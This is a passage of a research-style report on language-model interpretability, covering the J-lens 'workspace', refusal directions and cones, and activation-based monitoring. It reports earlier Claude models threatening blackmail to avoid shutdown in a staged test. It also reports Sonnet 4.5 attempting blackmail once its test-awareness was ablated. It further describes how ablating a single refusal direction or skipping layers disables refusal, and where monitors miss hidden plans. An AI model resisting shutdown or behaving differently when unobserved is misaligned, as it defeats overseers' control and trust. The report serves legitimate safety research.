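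Some attention heads also seem to specialise in moving J-space content between positions. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they pass on J-lens directions and how recognisable each direction remains afterwards, and called the top 1% in the workspace layers broadcast heads. They then told the model that someone may have implanted a thought, added a direction such as "lightning" to the user's message, and asked what the model noticed. It named the implanted concept 54% of the time. Ablating the broadcast heads reduced this to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. On ordinary text, ablating the broadcast heads changed the top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

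So this kind of report depends on a small set of components as well as a small set of directions. The concept is present at the user's message and the answer comes later, so some attention head has to move the concept to the later position. The remaining 0.09 suggests that other heads can do only a little of this, at least without retraining.

### Tasks that do not need the J-space

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question that followed. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted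 into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. A readout can therefore show the right concept even when the current task doesn't use it. The article *J-Space* interprets the result as evidence that there are two routes for the same fact and that the swap disrupts only one.

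The swap covered only the question, so while continuing the text, the model could still attend to the unedited Spanish passage and perhaps get its language from the J-space there. An experiment on line lengths avoids this weakness because its edit covered every position. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track roughly how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts while Sonnet did this, and an edit that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the count directly, numbers appeared, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the edit changed the answer from F to S.

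The question therefore affects whether information enters the J-space. The model has the count in every case, but puts it in the J-space only when the task requires reporting the count or using it in a further step. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that controls this.

They also ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They spared the words the model was likely to say next, so that they would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Results on 14 tasks divided as follows:

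| Little change, even with the widest ablation | Sonnet 4.5 falls well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Free-form trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a passage |
| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Two-step reasoning |

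Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and those that fail as flexible. This fits many of the results but not all. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet free-form trivia answers suffered badly while multiple-choice answers did not. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will prove automatic or flexible, and suggest defining "automatic" as not needing the J-space. But under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

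Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This is probably because the written words replace the missing concepts, since the model can draw on them when processing later tokens. A model that is allowed to write can use its own text to bypass the J-space, but a human can also read that text.

The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment that Gurnee's team ran at their suggestion. The model read a passage that hinted at France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model fail to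 avoid the word about five times as often. The model seems to need an early copy of a concept to avoid naming it, but not to name it.

### The J-space against the five tests

The tests from the start of the report suggest that the J-space is a bottleneck for some kinds of reasoning, but not for everything the model computes.

| Test | Evidence that it passes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of two-step answers | Swaps across four categories worked in only 40–53% of trials |
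| Necessary | Ablation nearly eliminates two-step reasoning | Classification, extraction and fluent text hardly need it |
| Narrow | About 25 directions at a time, with at most 10% of variance | Different directions are active in each activation |
| Hard to bypass | With the J-space clamped, the remainder redirected only 6% of answers | Written steps provide another route, and training might create more |
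| Readable | Each direction has a word attached | Some readouts make no sense, and many concepts have no single word |

By a rough calculation, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, specifying which 25 directions are active takes about 340 bits, and recording the strength of each with 8 bits takes another 200. The total is less than 1% of the 65,536 bits of raw storage in the single-position vector from the earlier example. A monitor would still have to check the whole vocabulary at every position, because the 25 active directions aren't fixed. The J-lens does this with one additional matrix multiplication per layer.

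Ablation also helps address the doubt about clamping. If the remainder had its own route to the answer, and "China" in the J-space was merely overriding it, removing "China" should have let that route produce the answer. Instead, two-step reasoning collapsed. This isn't decisive, since deleting ten directions at every position may also damage things the remainder needs. But the researchers controlled for general damage by removing random directions, and the model could still do many tasks after ablation, which also suggests that it wasn't broken in general.

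The largest gap is that none of these experiments trained a model under pressure to reach the same answers without the J-space. The researchers warn that a behaviour reinforced often enough might become a fixed routine that doesn't use the J-space, as is the case with continuing a Spanish passage. How hard the J-space is to bypass in a finished model is weak evidence of how hard it would be to bypass after such training.

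### A set, a stream or a workspace

In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims that the term "workspace" can confuse. The weakest is that a privileged set exists, meaning that only some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A privileged stream would also be unified by shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. A workspace in the full neuroscientific sense would be a stream with limited capacity that connects separate specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

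Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They see signs of a stream but aren't fully convinced, and they note that nobody has shown that the separate modules required by the full theory exist. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the modules haven't been shown.

This distinction matters when searching for bottlenecks. In a set, concepts for arithmetic and concepts for creative writing might reach the output by unrelated mechanisms and share only the property of making certain words more likely. Blocking one mechanism would leave the others intact. In a stream, the shared mechanisms would be places to intervene. The broadcast heads are a candidate, but Butlin and colleagues point out that their scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space or copy it imprecisely. They also expect the J-lens to find influential directions however the model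 is organised, because it selects them for their effects on later layers. Strong responses from MLP blocks are therefore weaker evidence of a hub than they appear.

They also doubt that the J-space matches the model's real workspace exactly, if it has one. A vocabulary can contain separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", but none for "sheepdog". The model might instead have one direction for dogs, another for sheepdogs, and perhaps others for a dog that acts and a dog that something happens to. A measurement by Gurnee and colleagues supports this doubt. In the early workspace layers, the MLP blocks amplified the sparse autoencoder directions most closely aligned with the J-space even more strongly than the J-lens directions, so those autoencoder directions may be closer to what the model uses. A capacity of 25 could then be too high, because several word directions stand for one concept,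 or too low, because some concepts have no token.

### Replications in other models

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and, with two collaborators, tested it on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts that models have some kind of "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results during a forward pass. He considers the J-lens a useful but imperfect way to read this space, which he thinks the model doesn't always use.

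Nanda writes that the core claims replicated, but the individual results were uneven:

| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean, with four or five overlapping bands |
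| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result for two-step questions is the most important one here, because it concerns the same kind of reasoning as the spider example. Nanda suggests that his questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were closely related in the model. It might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital, without ever settling on France as an intermediate step. Swapping "France" would then work only because it also shifts the activation away from "Paris". He thinks Gurnee and colleagues ruled this out for Claude by showing that the two swaps work at different depths. For Qwen, the replication supports the claim that the lens can read intermediate concepts more than the claim that answers depend on them.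 (Gemma-3-4B-it provides some independent support for the second claim, since Zahedi and colleagues redirected 92% of answers about state capitals by swapping the state at the city's token.)

The rhyme and arithmetic experiments may have failed because Qwen is a weaker model or because the replication contained errors, as Nanda acknowledges. He also expects edits to be less reliable than readings. A J-lens direction is only an estimate of the direction the model uses, so ablating it removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need a concept. Small models may not show the effects at all, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports one such failure.

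In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times in one forward pass, and also fitted a lens to Qwen3.6-27B for comparison. On a question about the diet of the largest land animal, related but unspoken words were absent in the lens readout below layer 20 of 64 and common from layer 24, about 38% of the way through. This matches where the workspace starts in Sonnet, although in Qwen some of these words persisted into the top layers.

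Both looped models showed workspace-like behaviour, but edits were harder to sustain. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times. It is trained so that the state at the end of every loop can be read as a prediction of the next word, and each new loop converts that state back into its own internal format. A concept such as "Italy" was readable in successive loops, but the average linear map from one loop to the next didn't preserve it. If the researchers edited the concept in only one loop, the next tended to compute the original again, so the information bypassed the edit. They had to maintain the edit through all the remaining loops.

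Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers sixteen times and feeds the encoded prompt back in at each repetition. J-lens edits acted only within a window of about two repetitions, but the fed-back prompt influenced the answer for much longer. When Wang and Reid replaced it with another prompt partway through, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they waited until the twelfth repetition. The core's own state is therefore not a lasting store that a single edit can change.

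The two kinds of verbal report also gave different results in Huginn. Edits to a concept that the model had computed itself changed what it said in 98% of cases, but it named none of the 97 concepts that the researchers injected. In another test, ablating one direction had no effect, but ablating ten did. As with the OR gate, someone who removed only one direction could have concluded that none of them mattered.

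### Content outside the J-space can still have effects

Gurnee and colleagues' clamping experiment suggests that the remainder of a concept has little effect by itself. Pranav Viswanath's *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* (2026) complicates this. Viswanath split concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephants" into a J-space part and a remainder, injected each part separately into Llama-3.3-70B, and asked the model what it noticed. The model reported the J-space part but never named the remainder. A natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation in text from which the activation can be rebuilt, identified the remainder almost every time.

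Viswanath found that the remainder still raised the log-probability of the injected concept's token by 21 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 1.3 billion. The model might still not choose that token, since a token that starts at one in ten billion would end up at only about 13%. When he combined the remainder of one concept with the J-space part of another, the model named only the concept in the J-space part, while the autoencoder identified both.

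This shows that a concept can influence a model that fails to report it. It is weaker evidence that this influence bypasses the J-space completely, because raising a word's score does not necessarily change a decision, and the remainder's influence may pass through the J-space in later layers, as it mostly did in Claude. The injections are also artificial, as Viswanath notes, and real activations may not separate a concept's two parts in this way.

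He also found that the model's ability to report a concept rose smoothly as he allowed more directions into the J-space part. The limit of about 25 directions is therefore partly the experimenter's choice, and someone who sets it too low will misclassify some reportable content as outside the J-space.

Nanda's explanation of why a shared space should exist also predicts that information with a single, specialised use is the most likely to bypass the J-space, even when it matters for the output. If many parts of a model produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a single shared direction is efficient. But when only one part produces a concept and only one other part reads it, sharing has no advantage, so those two parts can use a private direction.

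## How concentrated refusal is in a model's activations

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is the best-studied safety behaviour that may depend on a narrow subspace. Researchers can switch it on and off by changing activations along a single direction. That finding has held up well, but it is weaker evidence of where a model stores refusal than it first seemed.

### A direction from two averages

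Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, estimated a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual-stream activation h for each instruction at the same layer and position, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average h on harmful prompts − average h on harmless prompts

As with function vectors, each average keeps mainly what its prompts share, so r contains every systematic difference between the two sets. That could include a signal that the request is harmful, a signal to refuse, and accidental differences in wording, and the subtraction doesn't separate these.

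Ablating the direction r made the models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both effects held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. By the tests from the start of the report, r seemed necessary and sufficient for refusal, and about as narrow as a bottleneck can be. People with access to a model's weights can disable a mechanism this narrow, so it is a weak basis for safeguards that have to survive tampering.

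Later results were slightly less clear-cut. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and found that removing the direction lowered the share of harmful requests the model refused from 68% to 20%. The direction also affects more than refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating a direction found by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts, lowered the score only to 56.7.

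### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for several directions at once. They searched for perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ such that every mixture with nonnegative weights controls refusal:

refusal cone = all λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

Adding more of a refusal direction must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must stop the model from refusing harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones. A cone combines such directions using only non-negative weights, because a negative amount of one direction could cancel the effect of another. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family supported larger cones.

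One direction can be enough to control refusal even when the information is spread over two. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Both are 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when a + b is greater than 1.2. Setting a to 0 stops the model from refusing harmful prompts, even though b still distinguishes them from harmless ones.

If we set a to 0 on a harmful prompt, the sum falls to 1 and the model complies. The difference between the two averages is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. If we add that length to a alone on a harmless prompt, the sum rises to 1.41 and the model refuses. So a passes both tests. By symmetry b does too, and so does every direction between them, which together form a two-dimensional cone. But a doesn't hold all the information, because b is still 1 after we set a to 0, and a probe could still read from b that the prompt was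 harmful.

Unlike in the OR gate, removing either coordinate stops the refusal, because their sum has to pass a threshold that neither reaches alone. Real models may not work this way, but a threshold would explain how several directions can each seem necessary.

The example also shows that a cone is weak evidence for several mechanisms, because the outcome depends on a single sum. Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other. If a later layer computes b from a, ablating a removes b as well. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the other's activity unchanged across layers, and they still found several refusal directions that met it. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms, but a and b in the example would also meet the criterion if the model computed them separately,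 even though both feed the same sum.

### Enough to steer

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and requests the model has no means to carry out. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

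Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. Refusal rates are bound to be similar when a model refuses almost everything, so weaker settings provide better evidence, and there the directions also produced broadly the same trade-off. The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. The one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while those from safety refusals produced warnings about harm or illegality.

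Features found with sparse autoencoders suggested an explanation. A small core of features was active in refusals of all kinds, while a larger set was active in only one or a few categories. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of the core and some specialised features. Adding any of these directions activates the core, which is enough to make the model refuse.

When the researchers ablated the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. They also cite work by Nirmalendu Prakash and colleagues on a form of self-repair, in which some refusal features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

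Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed for control. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, where adding more directions brings little further improvement. In October 2026 they reported results for two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B:

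| | Refusal from safety training | Refusal in general contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The model declines to write a message bullying a child | Told to refuse everything, the model declines to explain nuclear fission |
| Contrast used to find directions | Harmful and harmless prompts | Refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question |
| Directions needed | One | Five, the most they tried, were not enough |

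Several methods of choosing the single safety direction worked about equally well, which is consistent with the finding about cones. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions needed to steer the model, while a cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that would each be enough alone.

In general contexts, ablating the subspace hardly reduced refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusal but also made many answers incoherent. The direction for safety refusals had little effect on general refusals in either model, although the two kinds of refusal can sound almost identical. Refusing because of an instruction relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which probably involves many paths through the network.

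Some of the contrast may come from the method, because Wang and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt for safety refusals but from the end of a finished answer for general refusals. A direction that represents a refusal already written may not be the one that causes the model to refuse. The experiment shows that five directions found this way are too few, but it doesn't rule out that another small set would work.

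Mistaken refusals of safe requests also seem less concentrated than refusals of harmful ones. Maskey and colleagues studied cases where a model refuses to translate or classify a sentence because it mentions violence. The directions for these refusals differed from task to task, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Ablating the direction for harmful requests reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

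### Why safety training may produce something so narrow

In August 2026, Labunets proposed in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the cause lies partly in the first words of the training examples. Developers often train refusal by pairing harmful prompts with answers such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and many of these answers start the same way.

Consider the update for the first word of one answer. Training makes that word more likely, and at the last layer this pushes the activation in the direction

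w_r − Σ pᵢwᵢ

Here w_r is the row of the unembedding matrix for the first word, and the sum is the average of all the rows, weighted by the probability pᵢ the model currently gives each word. If every answer starts with "I", w_r is the same in every example. As long as the sum doesn't vary too much, all the examples push the activations the same way.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Take a matrix with one row per prompt, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values from largest to smallest, which describe how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes. Then

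stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

In the notation of the entropy section, the stable rank is 1/p₁, where p₁ is the largest axis's share of the total squared length. It is 1 if all rows lie along one line, and it equals the number of axes if the rows extend equally along all of them. With squared singular values of 8, 1 and 1, it is 10/8, or 1.25, although the rows occupy three dimensions. Changes with a low stable rank are nearly low-rank in the ordinary sense, because a few directions account for almost all of them.

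If a table records only the first word of each refusal, its stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. The stable rank is 1.33 if three quarters of the refusals start with "I", and 8 if the refusals are split evenly among eight first words.

Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers, by subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation. These differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts. Simulated training updates on refusals had a similar stable rank. With their sign reversed, as is the study's convention, their average pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction, as the theory predicts. The match was only partial, with a cosine similarity of 0.56 between the main axis of the updates and the refusal direction in layer 7.

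In the most direct test, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set until it refused about 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced refusal by less. Since the questions were the same and the refusal rates similar, the variety of the openings is the most likely cause of both differences.

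The study used one small model and harmless questions. It also tested only the removal of one direction, so a mechanism spread over four directions might still fail if someone removed all four. Labunets writes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. The theory covers only the first word of each answer and only training by imitation, while developers also use other training methods.

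It is also unclear how much of the refusal mechanism comes from safety training. Labunets found that the base version of OLMo, before any instruction training, rarely refused and had no effective refusal direction. But Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Connor Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused a substantial share of requests, and refusal directions from the chat versions also worked in them. Safety training may therefore strengthen an existing mechanism in some models.

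### Recognising harm and refusing

At least part of the refusal process seems to exist before safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models. In the instruction-tuned versions, the MLP blocks pushed the residual stream towards refusal more strongly, and did so more selectively for harmful prompts. Safety training might therefore mainly connect an existing signal of harmfulness to a narrow set of responses.

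If a model detects harm and refuses in two separate steps, it could detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *Minionese* (2026) describes how Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated these steps in 2025. They found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and one for refusal at the tokens between the instruction and the model's answer. Under some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the refusal signal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained.

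Other studies have since found the same separation in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. *HARC* (2026) found a similar structure in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a separation between harm and refusal in a multilingual model. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95. The change that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to them at every layer. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, although part of this may only reflect the general growth of the residual stream. A model like this can detect harm equally well in two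 languages but refuse more often in one of them.

*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger pattern in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The similarity between the recognition and refusal directions was about −0.9 in early layers and at chance level in deep ones. The −0.9 may be partly an artefact of how the directions were calculated. The recognition direction is roughly the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts when the attention heads behind refusal are switched off. The refusal direction is roughly the same difference in the intact model, minus the recognition direction, and subtracting a vector tends to make the result point away from it.

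The two signals can still be connected even if their directions are at right angles. Wu and colleagues pushed activations along the recognition direction on 100 ambiguous prompts. Mistral and Qwen then interpreted most of them as malicious and refused about 93% of those. Llama mostly answered them with a warning. In Mistral and Qwen, at least, a stronger harm signal still led to refusal, which is what we would expect if later layers read the recognition direction and write to the refusal direction.

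Models also seem to differ in the information refusal depends on. In two of the four models studied in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, although the evidence for one of them, GPT-OSS, was only correlational. In a third, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. The models also committed to refusing at different points, and in some cases the commitment was reversible.

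### Readable at layer 16, settled later

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) measured the gap between recognition and refusal using models that skip some layers to save computation. One of these, FlexiDepth, is based on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct and can skip only layers 17 to 32. On a set of adversarial prompts, it gave harmful answers 41.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary model.

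The model became less safe even though it could still detect harm. Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer on the activation at the prompt's last token. At layer 16, the probe's AUROC on new prompts was 0.946. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still had a positive danger score at layer 20 but ended in a harmful answer.

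They then skipped or restored a single later layer, leaving everything else the same. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer. In one case, restoring a layer turned a harmful answer into a safe refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change. The decision to refuse can therefore remain open after harm is readable in the activations, but for most of the refusals they tested, no single later layer was critical.

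The layers that mattered most came soon after the probe's layer. On one set of prompts, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut harmful answers from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 gave 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring all the skipped layers while the model read the prompt cut harmful answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, but restoring them only while it wrote the answer cut them to 36.4%. In this model, the outcome seems to be mostly settled before the first word of the answer, a few layers after the probe can detect harm. A model that never skips layers might have more redundancy and be harder to push toward either refusing or answering.

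Another experiment suggests that the activation at layer 16 somewhat influences refusal. Li and Harris took a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its last activation at that layer with one from a request about exploiting them. The output began with a disclaimer that the model couldn't provide tutorials, but instructions for repairing the flaws still followed. A random replacement of the same length didn't produce the disclaimer. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the activation making refusal more likely without determining it.

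A fact can therefore be readable at one place in the model while the decision that depends on it is made at another. A probe at layer 16 could flag many of the 62 requests that the model went on to answer, which makes it useful for monitoring. But it wouldn't show whether the model was about to refuse, and protecting the harm signal at that layer wouldn't protect the later steps that turn that signal into a refusal.

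## Monitoring a model at its bottlenecks

A probe that detects harmful requests partway through a model, like the one at layer 16, becomes a monitor once the developer adds a rule for turning its readings into alarms and a procedure for handling them. An alarm can be useful wherever in the model the probe is placed. A bottleneck helps more when the developer wants to be reassured by the absence of an alarm, because that is justified only if the relevant information would have had to pass through the monitored place.

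### From an activation to an alarm

The developer first chooses a layer and a set of token positions, which in chat models can include the user's message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a chat model with its base version on a message from a user who reports taking Tylenol. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the chat model's J-lens readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safe" when it was 1,000 mg. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. A monitor on the chat model could therefore detect the danger before the model wrote anything.

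The monitor then computes a score. For a linear probe, this is

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, and the vector w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. A J-lens monitor could instead count how many words from a watchlist appear among the top ten.

A conversation has many positions, so the monitor has to combine their scores. If it uses the highest one, false alarms accumulate. Suppose each position has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by accident. Over 10,000 positions, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 10% if the errors are independent. (Neighbouring positions usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower.)

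When the combined score exceeds the threshold, the monitor escalates the case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes two kinds of response, automated safeguards and human review.

The cost varies enormously between methods. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, vectors of 4,096 values and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Processing one token takes it roughly 8 billion multiplications, which gives these rough estimates:

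| Monitor | Multiplications per position | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 4,096 | Less than a millionth |
| J-lens, one layer, whole vocabulary | 524 million | 7% |
| J-lens, 17 layers, whole vocabulary | 8.9 billion | About the same |
| Natural-language autoencoder, 200-token description | 1.6 trillion | 200 times |

Seventeen layers cover about the same share of the model's depth as the layers where the J-lens gave useful readouts in Sonnet 4.5. Scoring only 100 watchlist words at these seventeen layers would take less than 0.1% of the compute needed to run the model, but the monitor could no longer rank those words against the rest of the vocabulary.

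### When the behaviour is rare

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations and 100 of them contain the behaviour. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general,

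share of alarms that are correct = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The developer can lower the false positive rate or send the flagged conversations to a second, more expensive check. In the last row below, the second check keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones:

| Set-up | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
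|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| False positive rate of 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Rate of 1%, then a second check | 81 | 200 | 29% |

The second row is optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually lowers the catch rate too. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the layer-16 probe, with its AUROC of 0.946, catches only about 48% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 15% at 0.05%. AUROC can be high even when these catch rates are low because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too much traffic for anyone to review.

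Developers have deployed probes in arrangements like the one in the last row. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defense against jailbreaks in which a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Combining linear probes with separate classifier models let the system use about a fortieth of the compute of a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, which is an upper limit on the share it refused by mistake, since some of the refusals were presumably correct.

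Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) found that probes often failed when moved from short inputs to long ones, and proposed new ways of combining information from different positions in the input. Pairing a probe with a language model that classifies the cases the probe is unsure about gave the best accuracy for little compute. The work informed probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

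Both systems look for misuse by users. Developers can write or collect many labelled examples of such misuse, but they have far fewer real examples of a model secretly working against its instructions. This makes it harder to train a probe to detect that behavior and to measure the probe's error rates.

### What a bottleneck adds

A bottleneck lets a monitor read fewer activations. A 32-layer model processing 1,000 tokens has 32,000 residual-stream activations. If the relevant information had to pass through one layer at ten known positions, the monitor could read only those ten. This saves compute and gives the monitor fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

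The other benefit is that the absence of an alarm becomes better evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is pursuing a hidden plan. If the monitor would catch 90% of such plans and rarely raises false alarms, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 1%. If half of such plans bypass the monitored place and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 6%.

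This assurance matters when someone wants to use a clean reading as evidence that a model is safe to release. It isn't necessary for a monitor that only finds some cases, such as a probe on one route of the OR network.

### A staged blackmail scenario

Anthropic's audits with the J-lens are the most detailed public tests of monitoring at a possible bottleneck in production models. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. According to Anthropic, some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

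As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" at the messages about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as staged.

To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" at every position in the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

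| | Unedited | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still declined in most of the edited runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But the result suggests that a model can look safer in an evaluation than it would be if it believed the situation was real.

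Neel Nanda has a simpler explanation for some of the effect. J-lens directions influence which words a model is likely to write, so removing them makes it less likely to write "this is a test" in its reasoning, and what it writes there affects what it decides. On this view, the edit might change behaviour mainly by suppressing that sentence, with little effect on any unstated belief.

Nanda still expects a real effect in the same direction, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports him. The model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the 180 unedited runs. If that alone were enough to produce blackmail at the edited runs' 7% rate, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. This isn't conclusive, since the model may have had other reasons for declining in those runs.

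### Fabricated scores and planted goals

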